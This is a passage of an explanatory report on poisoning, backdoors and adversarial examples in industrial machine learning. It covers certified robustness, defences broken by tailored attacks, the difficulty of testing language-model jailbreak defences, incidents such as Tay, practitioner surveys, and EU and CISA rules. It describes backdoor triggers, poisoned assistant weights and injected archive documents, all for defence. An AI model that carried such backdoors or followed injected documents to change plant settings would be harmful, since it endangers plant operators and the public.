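where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.58.

That radius allows only a tiny change to each value when an attacker alters the whole image. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a total length of 0.58 spread evenly over every value comes to 0.0015 per value, or about 0.4 on the 0–255 scale. The RobustBench tests allow changes of up to 8, so the certificate doesn't cover most of their attacks. Adding more noise would extend the radius if the network could still recognise a crack through it.

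The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 100 copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.37. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises to 0.62. But if the network takes 5 milliseconds per copy and processes them one at a time, 1,000 copies take five seconds, which is too long for a line that checks two cherries a second.

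Smoothing has been less successful against poisoning. According to Levine and Feizi, an early attempt to apply it to training data could certify robustness to a total change equivalent to two pixels across 13,007 pictures.

### Robust to what?

Every figure for adversarial robustness measures resistance to a particular kind of change. Adversarial training with a limit of 8 per pixel prepares a network for faint changes spread over the whole picture. A small sticker leaves most pixels alone but may change the rest by 200, which this training doesn't cover. Tilting the camera slightly can also change many pixels by more than 8 without adding anything suspicious to the picture.

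*Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten RobustBench models against input changes measured in three ways and claims that this exposes worst-case failures that a single measure would miss. Engineers can include several kinds of change in adversarial training, but each one adds computing time and may further reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Training for a plant should allow large changes to a few sensors that share a controller or a cabinet, because an attacker usually controls only some of the sensors. It should not copy the limit on pixel changes from image research. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly points out that what harm an adversary could do, and how, depends on the domain.

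### Does robustness to inputs help against poison?

Training helps a great deal against one kind of poisoning. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studied clean-label availability attacks, which slightly alter the training pictures. One attack in the paper adds the same faint random pattern to every picture in a class. An ordinary network learns to recognise the pattern instead of the object, then does badly on clean pictures, which lack the pattern.

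On CIFAR-10 training data altered by six poisoning attacks, networks trained the ordinary way reached 9.40% to 61.35% accuracy on clean test pictures, while adversarially trained networks reached 82.84% to 86.74%. When the training data was not poisoned, ordinary training did better, at 94.62% against 85.18%.

Tao and colleagues also prove why this works. If the attacker moved each picture by no more than ε, the original lies within ε of the poisoned version. Adversarial training pushes the network to give the right answer everywhere within that distance, including on the original. The network's average loss on the original data therefore can't exceed its worst-case loss on the poisoned data. The proof doesn't apply if the defender assumes a smaller ε than the attacker used, and the bound may be too loose to be useful if the defender assumes a much larger one.

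A factory with its own clean test photographs would notice a network with 10% accuracy and wouldn't deploy it. Adversarial training would still let the factory use poisoned data that it couldn't easily replace. Adversarial training would matter more if the test photographs came from the same supplier as the training photographs, because a network that had learned the supplier's pattern would pass the test. Tao and colleagues found that adding clean pictures to the training set also helped, and they recommend using both methods.

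However, adversarial training can strengthen backdoors, as it did in experiments that Tao and colleagues cite. This may be because it teaches a network to ignore faint details and rely more on bold ones, such as a blue dot. A factory could spend eleven times as much on training and get a network that is harder to fool with invisible changes but more reliably passes cracked cherries marked with a blue dot.

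### Defences that failed against tailored attacks

Many published defences worked only until someone designed an attack for them. Some made the network's gradient useless to attackers, so attacks that followed the gradient failed even though adversarial examples still existed. RobustBench lists both a model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has since achieved with another attack.

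One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the gradient change abruptly. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but fell to 7.40% when researchers ran more attempts, including many with an attack that uses no gradient. The accuracy of a defence based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers calculated adversarial examples on the network it was built from and used them against the defence. Four other defences on the leaderboard score below 1.5%.

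MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's features, once appeared to hold the robustness record at 75.28%. An attack reduced this to 73.10%, below the current leader, by replacing the suppression step with a smoother one when calculating gradients. Bunzel's 2026 comparison still ranks MeanSparse first at 75.28%. The correction is too small to change a firm's decision, but it shows why robustness figures should include the attack used and the date of the test.

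### Language models are harder to test

A researcher can define a successful attack on an image classifier as one that causes a wrong label while keeping changes to the pixels within a set limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that defences for large language models lack such a definition, which makes progress hard to measure. An attacker can write anything, and whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement.

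Researchers often ask another language model to make that judgement. Rando and colleagues warn that the judge may be vulnerable to attack, or may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that both miss. A model that refuses every request also looks perfectly safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well.

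The worst case is also harder to find for language models. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly the way PGD adjusts pixels, and Rando and colleagues report that human attackers still outperform automated methods. Passing an automated test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a test result from March may not apply to the model a firm is using in June.

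A rigorous test of a defence against poisoning needs a clean model to compare with the poisoned one, and training a leading language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars. Researchers can run controlled experiments on smaller models, as Souly and colleagues did with 72 of them, but those experiments don't establish how a defence would work on the largest models.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that the field looks worse because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. They recommend working on well-defined problems to make scientific progress. An industrial firm may find this easier than a chatbot company does, because it can define failure narrowly. For instance, it can test whether any document in the maintenance archive makes the assistant change a pump's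 settings, or, better, deny the assistant permission to change them.

### What can an industrial team afford?

The computation these defenses need depends largely on the size of the model. If a small sensor detector takes one minute to train and one millisecond to run, a plant can train 20 copies on different weeks of data in 20 minutes and get all their votes within 20 milliseconds, which is easily fast enough if it takes one reading a second. Replacing an average with a median adds almost no computation. A small PLC may not have room for 20 models, but an ordinary computer that monitors the plant's readings probably does.

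An inspection network is harder to protect. In Wang and Feizi's tests, 16 smaller networks that voted on each picture took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network, but they took six to eight times as long to use. That was still only about 2 milliseconds per picture on a graphics card processing pictures in batches. Accuracy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than speed, because a factory with 300 photographs of defects would have fewer than 19 to train each network.

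Adversarial training does not increase the time a network of a given size takes to judge a picture. The long training run happens once, or once for each retraining, and may be practical for a small network that trains overnight. The lasting drawback is mistakes on ordinary parts. PatchGuard, which trains partly on attacked pictures, scored at least 11 points lower on clean pictures than the four undefended inspection models compared with it earlier. If only trusted staff can reach the camera and its files, the factory would accept those mistakes every day to stop an attack that restricted access already makes difficult.

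False alarms matter even more in a control room. A detector that makes a decision every minute makes 1,440 a day, so a one-percentage-point rise in its false alarm rate adds about 14 false alarms a day. Operators will soon start dismissing alarms without checking them. If the plant then retrains the detector on readings from dismissed alarms, the defence against hostile inputs has opened a new route for poisoned data to enter the training set.

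A sensible team would therefore start with medians, caps on how much one source can contribute, and a vote among a few models where there is enough data. It should reserve adversarial training for models that must accept inputs from strangers, such as malware scanners, and test it with changes those strangers could make. Before relying on any of these defences, the team should give an engineer a copy of the model, a full description of the defence and a week to break it.

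## How often do these attacks happen, and how worried are practitioners?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often these attacks happen. The real cases described below involve a chatbot, a malware-sharing service and a face-recognition system, and none is a confirmed attack on a model in an industrial plant. When researchers asked organisations which attack on their models would hurt them most, the most common answer was poisoning. But practitioners generally worry more about conventional threats such as phishing, malware and stolen data.

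### Tay and the ransomware samples

The most famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from the people who talked to it and released on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, Tay was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft suspended it and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, according to *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016). Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

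People clearly attacked Tay, but it is less clear how much of the attack was poisoning. The Hacker News reported that users got some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat their messages. A chatbot can do that without learning anything, so those tweets aren't evidence of poisoning. eWeek, in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, reported that Tay later produced offensive conversations of its own, which is closer to how a model that had learned from abuse would behave. Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell how many tweets each cause produced.

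The second case concerns VirusTotal, a service that lets people upload suspicious files and shares them with security firms. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. They found that someone had submitted many samples of it through a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples were all equivalent when compared by the text strings they contained. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists the attacker as unknown. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a detection system that classified harmless files as malware.

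This is a clearer example of data poisoning than Tay because security firms train their classifiers on shared samples. But nobody can be sure what the submitters wanted without knowing who they were.

An accident can look much like a poisoning attack. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) quotes a practitioner whose new malware model performed worse than the previous one because a single family of malware had dominated its training data. The practitioner thought this resembled an attack, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

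Criminals have also used evasion. Mink and colleagues cite attackers who got past face recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and impersonated its customers.

### Demonstrations and ordinary malware

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. According to Yee Wei Law, who teaches a course on the subject, MITRE and Microsoft released the first version in 2020 with firms including Bosch and Airbus. The catalogue draws on real attacks, demonstrations by security testers and academic research into what is possible, so the number of entries is not a count of attacks by criminals or hostile states.

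Hack Liberty's copy of an early ATLAS case list has eleven titles. Two of them, Tay and VirusTotal, mention poisoning, and none mentions a factory, power station or other industrial plant. Another of the listed cases, MITRE's own attack on a face identification system, was a demonstration. According to PromptRiskDB, a later version of the catalogue links its entry on poisoned training data to a case called "Web-Scale Data Poisoning". This is Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains, which was also a demonstration.

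Security companies also submit cases. Trend Micro describes one of its own as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" against an AI model in the cloud. Its researchers had found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which are online stores for packaged software. Of these, 70% allowed outsiders to change their contents, and the researchers also found 1,453 AI models that an attacker could have exploited. These figures may be accurate, but they don't show that anyone had tampered with the models. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when customers mistake exposure for an attack.

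Reports of malicious models on public hubs need similar care. Some model file formats can contain a program that runs as soon as someone loads the file. A file that steals passwords this way is ordinary malware. The model inside may work normally, and a scanner can look for the hidden program. In a poisoned model such as Tran and colleagues' coding assistant, the harmful behaviour is in the weights, so a scanner has no such program to find. A count of malicious files on a hub is weak evidence of how common poisoning is unless it separates these two kinds.

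Propaganda on the web is harder still to classify. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from a propaganda site, it may have learned the claim during training or found it in a web search. Only the first could be data poisoning, and even then the publisher may have been trying to influence people rather than models. Graf and colleagues' experiment with planted comments doesn't show how often anyone does this.

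The closest industrial precedent is the Stuxnet attack on nuclear centrifuges, but it did not have to fool a machine-learning model. These cases are not enough to show that poisoning is already common in plants.

### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can reveal attacks that never reached the news. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe what had happened.

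| What the respondent described | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack | 4 |
| Too vague to classify, or no description | 9 |

So only five of the 24 had described an attack on machine learning, and two of those cases are doubtful. In both, autonomous vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third evasion case, job seekers used spam to improve their chances.

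One of the two poisoning reports was vague and mentioned only systems retrained to give false outputs. The other is the most relevant to a factory. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it, which harmed the models. This resembles the labelling contractor in the soother example, but the motive was fear of losing a job rather than a plan to get defective products through inspection. Stalling isn't poisoning, and the respondent didn't specify how much of the trouble was sabotage.

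Two cases among 139 respondents is 1.4%. If they had been a random sample, the true share could be between about 0.2% and 5%. Even then, it would be a share of people, not of firms or models, and it couldn't be converted into a yearly rate because the question didn't specify a time period.

In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), one of 15 interviewees described ordinary criminals who committed semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in an AI system or in the processes around it. The interviewee thought these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. A firm could easily record such a case as fraud, and it would not appear in a count of attacks on models.

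### Which attacks worry them most?

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations about how they protected their models. At each, they spoke to a developer and to someone responsible for security, though in some organisations one person held both roles. They listed eleven attacks on machine learning and asked which one would affect the organisation most.

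| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Copying the model | 6 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Reconstructing private training data | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

The counts add up to 29, but each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack, so at least one figure must be wrong. The error is too small to change the attacks' ranking.

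An organisation could choose poisoning from this list without considering it urgent. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and only five claimed a working knowledge of the subject. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first partly because people remembered Tay, which had been in the news, and one financial technology firm did mention Tay when explaining its answer.

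The sample is also a poor guide to industrial firms. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, while only one processed food and one worked in agriculture. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a sticker on a road sign. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because none of the organisations had products like cars or drones. Manufacturers that use robot arms and inspection cameras might well answer differently.

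Grosse and colleagues first asked an open question about the most pressing security challenges, before describing any particular attack. They sorted the answers by topic, and one answer could count under several. Respondents mentioned problems with data, such as leaks and safe sharing, 52 times, conventional security 35 times, and attacks on machine learning 21 times. The attacks on machine learning included seven mentions of poisoning and three of evasion. Some answers about data were so vague that they might have included poisoning.

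When the researchers later described specific attacks, respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't access their training data. Others doubted that anyone would bother. About half of the respondents considered an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% considered one likely or very likely.

These surveys compare poisoning with other security threats, not with long-term AI risks. Kumar and colleagues explicitly excluded failures that don't involve an attacker, including reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on its objective. Respondents who chose poisoning had no way to say how worried they were, if at all, about loss of human control over AI.

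### Does knowing more make people worry more?

In the survey of 139 practitioners, the 40 who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated them as more relevant than the other 99 did, but were no more likely to have experienced one. Grosse and colleagues point out that learning about the attacks may make people worry, or people who already worry may decide to learn about them.

Whether respondents had experienced a circumvention did not predict how seriously they took any of the attacks. This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference, because only 24 respondents had experienced one and most of them did not describe an attack on machine learning.

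The survey also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. This suggests that respondents could tell real threats from a fake one on average, but that a high rating from any one person is weak evidence that a threat is real.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) finds a similar link between knowledge and concern, but on much weaker evidence. The researchers surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni board. They report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference.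 They ran six tests on this sample, and with a standard correction for multiple tests, only one result, concerning a background in privacy, would remain significant.

Five of the 12 (42%) had found security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. These are weaknesses that someone could exploit, and finding one doesn't mean an attack had occurred. Eight of the 12 had worked with neural networks, and five of those eight chose poisoned training data as the best description of how someone might attack one.

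In the academic half of the study, fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two hacking challenges, one of which was to poison a bakery's chatbot until it put a cookie in the wrong product category. Afterwards, more of them than before disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. This result is useful for teachers, but it doesn't show whether academics worry about poisoning more than people in industry do.

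### Why so few firms defend their models

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people who built machine-learning models or prepared data for them. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks.

Several of the interviewees did industrial work. One, who had built a model to find faulty car parts, saw leaked data as the main security issue and could think of no security problem specific to models. This person tested the model by promising colleagues a treat if they could break it. Colleagues who type in strange inputs will find some mistakes, but are unlikely to find a backdoor or carefully calculated pixel changes. An engineer who classified oil and gas reserves usually had no part in gathering the data. A specialist who made predictions for logistics said deadlines left no time for defences and protecting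 the model was the security programmer's job.

In most of these companies, nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the model. The people who built it often didn't know how colleagues had collected the data, and the security team rarely worked with either group. This makes poisoning particularly hard to manage, because the attack happens during data collection and the damage appears after deployment. A data scientist may assume that internal data is safe without knowing whether anyone has checked it.

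Some interviewees misunderstood the attacks. One worked for a company that let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, but believed an adversarial example would require access to the company's servers. Others assumed general security measures were enough. Interviewees also mentioned the cost of specialists and the loss of accuracy, and one thought a bank would refuse to give up any accuracy.

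The exception was a data scientist who worked on defence intelligence and said that his team saw such attacks "all the time", but that many engineers regarded the threat as a bogeyman. Both views may be reasonable, because a military intelligence agency has determined enemies and a firm that forecasts furniture sales probably doesn't.

### How many models could an outsider reach?

A firm can estimate its exposure even if it has never noticed an attack. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. About 9% worked for carmakers or their suppliers.

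Most respondents (71.6%) said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said it was open to the public. Attackers could still reach some of the closed datasets indirectly, because many contained material from public sources. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by others, so an attacker could poison the original model without touching the firm's data.

Evasion was possible more often. About a third of respondents (34.6%) let outsiders submit inputs to their models without access to the models' internals. Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attacker would need.

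The survey also suggests that many published attacks assume too much access. Grosse and colleagues compared their results with 16 poisoning studies that Cinà and colleagues had reviewed. Thirteen altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three altered more. Few respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, and most took either none or a great deal.

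Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited access may help explain why researchers have found so few incidents. This is plausible for attacks by strangers, but the 71.6% figure doesn't cover employees, such as a maintenance technician who can recalibrate a sensor. The figure's accuracy also depends on respondents knowing every route into their data, and Mink and colleagues' interviewees often didn't know how their companies collected data.

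### Why the true rate is hard to estimate

An attack appears in these figures only if somebody notices the damage, recognises it as an attack and reports it. Suppose attackers poison 100 models, and the owners notice problems in 20, recognise 10 of those as attacks and report two. The figures would be the same if attackers had poisoned only four models and the owners had reported two. The number of reports is therefore almost useless without some idea of how many attacks go unreported.

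Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested that people were guessing, so the researchers decided they couldn't use the responses.

Some attacks are also much easier to notice than others, so public cases overrepresent conspicuous ones. Anyone on Twitter could see that something had gone wrong with Tay, but if a backdoored inspection network passes a few cracked cherries, the factory will probably attribute the mistakes to the network's normal error rate. There is still no more evidence that hidden attacks are common than that they are rare.

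Firms have good reasons to keep quiet about the attacks they recognise. A supplier that admits to a poisoned inspection model may have to recall products and could lose customers. One person invited to Grosse and colleagues' anonymous survey refused because of confidentiality, and some respondents who reported a circumvention gave no details.

Researchers recruited respondents for the survey of 139 through their own contacts and several online communities, one of them devoted to a software toolkit for adversarial robustness. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject or considered it irrelevant. The survey therefore probably overrepresents people who take these attacks seriously. But up to a quarter of the respondents were academics with no industry experience, who would have had little chance to see a real attack.

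Mink and colleagues reduced the first problem by not mentioning security when they advertised the interviews. But they recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and the engineers who run a refinery's control room may not look for work there.

None of these studies focused on manufacturers or operators of critical infrastructure. The surveys by Kumar, Grosse and Mink also date from 2023 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about firms that have since connected language models to their maintenance archives.

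Looking for poisoned data directly would give a more useful figure. Researchers could choose plants at random, compare the records in each plant's data historian with an old backup, and have independent inspectors recheck a sample of the training labels. They would miss false readings that had entered through a live sensor, and they couldn't always tell sabotage from carelessness. But they would know how many plants they had examined, and they wouldn't have to rely on plant staff to notice a problem.

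## What do security standards and laws require of industrial firms?

The EU AI Act names data poisoning and adversarial examples, but the relevant rules don't apply until December 2027 and will cover only some industrial systems. Most other documents on the subject are voluntary. They recommend that firms record where data came from, retest models after retraining and keep a way to run the plant without AI.

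### What the AI Act says about attacks

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts most of its technical requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Suppliers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The Act defines model poisoning as tampering with pre-trained components, so the term would cover a sabotaged model that a supplier downloads and adapts.

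The general duty refers to "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits an intruder better than a labelling contractor with a valid login. The list of attacks that follows is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so a supplier would be unwise to ignore insiders.

The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* adds that protection should suit the system's risks and context. The law firm Lewis Silkin also finds "some element of proportionality" in the duty. A supplier therefore doesn't have to stop every conceivable attack, but the article doesn't specify how accurate a model must remain under attack or how many poisoned records it must withstand.

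### Which industrial systems count as high-risk?

Under the EU AI Act, an industrial system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A model that is a safety component of a product covered by the product safety laws in Annex I is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product.

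The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety don't qualify. The table applies these rules to some typical systems, though the details of a real product could change its classification.

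| System | Likely to be high-risk? | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Model that monitors pressure in water mains to prevent bursts | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Vision system that stops a robot arm when a person comes close | Yes, if the machine needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| Detector that only looks for intruders on a plant's network | Probably not | – |
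| Forecast of electricity demand used to buy fuel | Probably not | – |
| Camera that sorts parts by colour | No | – |

The omission of the network detector is surprising, since much of the research on attacks against plants concerns such detectors. A recital in the 2024 Act says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, though recitals only guide interpretation and aren't binding. A lawyer could argue that the detector still counts as one if its failure would endanger people by allowing an intruder to overflow a tank.

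The soother factory's inspection network would probably not be covered either, because it isn't part of the soother and a camera over a conveyor belt doesn't usually need outside assessment.

Older systems can also be exempt. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. A detector first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale under the exemption in 2032. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal water plants, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

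### Machinery and connected products

The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which Article 15 applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, gives the right date but lists machinery alongside medical devices without mentioning this separate route.

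The Machinery Regulation has some relevant rules, most of which apply from January 2027. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour need outside assessment.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a data connection, including many products that the AI Act does not regulate, such as a networked camera for sorting parts. From December 2027, manufacturers must assess these products' cybersecurity risks and fix vulnerabilities for as long as they support them. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covers only passwords and software updates therefore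 shouldn't count as showing compliance on data poisoning.

### Supplier or operator?

Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A factory that builds a high-risk model for its own use is both. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* applies the robustness duty to both providers and deployers, but Article 16 of the Act makes the provider responsible for meeting it.

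The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. It must also ensure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data. In a plant, the operator usually controls the sensors and the historian while the supplier controls the training method, so poisoned readings can go unchecked unless their contract assigns the checking to one of them.

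An operator that substantially changes a system can become its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The Omnibus made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine.

Providers must also have written agreements to get the information they need from the companies that supply their models and other components. This rule exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. A supplier that builds its detector on a small model from a public hub may therefore get no promises about that model's training data.

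### What the voluntary guidance asks for

Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy creates no legal duty and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on how the AI system is used. A plant and its supplier can use it as a shared vocabulary for a contract, but they still have to decide how much protection they need.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, is much more specific about data. It recommends keeping a signed record of where data came from and how it changed, in which nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision. It also recommends that firms check outside datasets before accepting them and validate a model again whenever it receives new data or user feedback. An operator's dismissal of an alarm would count as feedback if the plant used it for retraining.

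It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data can honestly certify this, so a buyer should ask what the supplier checked and how. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

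The guidance closest to a plant engineer's work is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries co-wrote. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The guidance recommends that operators keep training data under their own control and find out how suppliers use it. It also recommends testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the plant.

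For systems already in use, CISA recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and keeping people involved when AI actively controls equipment. It also warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

CISA advises operators to update models continuously with new plant data to improve their precision. As the cooling water example showed, each update also gives an attacker an opportunity to shift what the model treats as normal. CISA also recommends validating models in simulation before deployment, and a plant shouldn't adopt frequent updates without that check.

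CISA also refers operators to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, on baseline security requirements, their implementation and the data supply chain. Under the baseline document, TS 104 223, developers should record where publicly sourced training data came from and test a major update as if it were a new model. But according to CISA, current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than industrial plants.

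IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, sets separate requirements for plant owners, service providers and equipment makers. It calls for dividing the plant into zones and controlling the traffic between them, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach a sensor or the historian. If an attack prevents normal operation, equipment should be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state. However, the standards were designed around conventional control equipment, and a check for impossible readings won't catch a poisoned reading within the normal range.

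### An anomaly detector in a water plant

Suppose a supplier releases a detector in 2028 that warns a water plant when chlorine dosing becomes dangerous. The detector is meant to protect health, so it is probably high-risk under Annex III. The supplier must document the design and training data, state in the instructions how accurate and robust the detector is, and show what it has done about poisoning and adversarial examples.

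The supplier assesses its own compliance. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor. The operator should therefore read the test reports, rather than rely on the conformity mark, to learn which attacks the supplier tried, how many sensors the attacker controlled in those tests and whether the attacker knew the design.

The operator should also test the detector on recordings from its own plant, send data out of the control network without giving the supplier permanent access to that network, and keep a fixed chlorine alarm that doesn't depend on the model. European water companies above a certain size already have general cybersecurity duties under a 2022 directive, NIS2, whether or not they use AI.

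No single document sets out a retraining procedure, but the operator and supplier could combine the law and guidance as follows:

1. The operator freezes the new readings, checks their signatures and compares older records with a protected backup.
2. An engineer reviews unusual periods and dismissed alarms before the readings enter the training set.
3. The supplier trains a copy away from the live plant and tests it on a fixed set of normal recordings and simulated attacks.
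4. Both compare the copy with the current detector and with the version they approved at installation.
5. The new detector runs alongside the old one without affecting the plant. A named engineer then approves or rejects it, and the operator keeps the old version.

Comparing each retrained model with the original prevents an attacker from hiding a large change in many small ones. Suppose the operator accepts any retraining that raises the highest permitted chlorine reading by no more than 0.02 milligrams per litre. Twelve monthly retrainings could raise it by 0.24 milligrams per litre and pass every check. A limit on the total change since installation would prevent this, although engineers would have to review that limit when the process itself changes.

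The AI Act also gives the supplier a reason to plan retraining in advance. Changes that the supplier specified and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications. If the operator retrains the detector in a way the supplier never assessed, and this affects the detector's compliance, the operator may take on the supplier's duties under the Act.

### What are "appropriate" measures?

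The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires resilience to attacks, but no known defence, even a certified one, provides this in general. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions and try to connect its legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to help the people writing standards and benchmarks.

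Harmonised standards are meant to clarify what the law requires of suppliers, because a supplier that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that would let firms comply with the AI Act and product safety law together. Standards can specify tests and records, but they can't protect systems against attacks for which researchers have found no defence.

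The existing documents mostly require a sound process. Fraunhofer FOKUS turns Article 15 into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the firm has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. An auditor can check those answers, but nobody can currently certify that a large network contains no backdoor. A supplier could also answer yes to every question after testing the system against only a weak attack.

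Companies including BP, Darktrace and Nozomi Networks contributed to CISA's guidance on operational technology. The guidance advises firms to assume that an AI model will sometimes fail, and to limit the damage with human oversight and conventional controls. This suits a plant well, because a fixed chlorine alarm still works whether the model fails because of poisoned data, an adversarial example or an ordinary software fault. It helps less when the model is a detector meant to catch subtle attacks that stay within every fixed limit, because those attacks don't set off fixed alarms.

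A buyer can make "appropriate" more precise by putting a threat model in the contract. For example, the contract could require the supplier to show by testing that someone who controls one chlorine sensor for the two weeks before retraining can't hide a specified overdose. It could also require the supplier to repeat the test after every retraining and whenever researchers publish a stronger attack.

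## Why do industrial firms put these attacks ahead of long-term AI risks, and are they right to?

The best reason for a firm to put data poisoning and adversarial examples ahead of long-term AI risks is that it can do something about these attacks, whereas it can do almost nothing on its own to stop people losing control of AI. This justifies the priority in most firms' own spending, but it isn't evidence that the attacks matter more to the world, or even that they are a factory's most urgent security problem.

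### Do firms really rank them this way?

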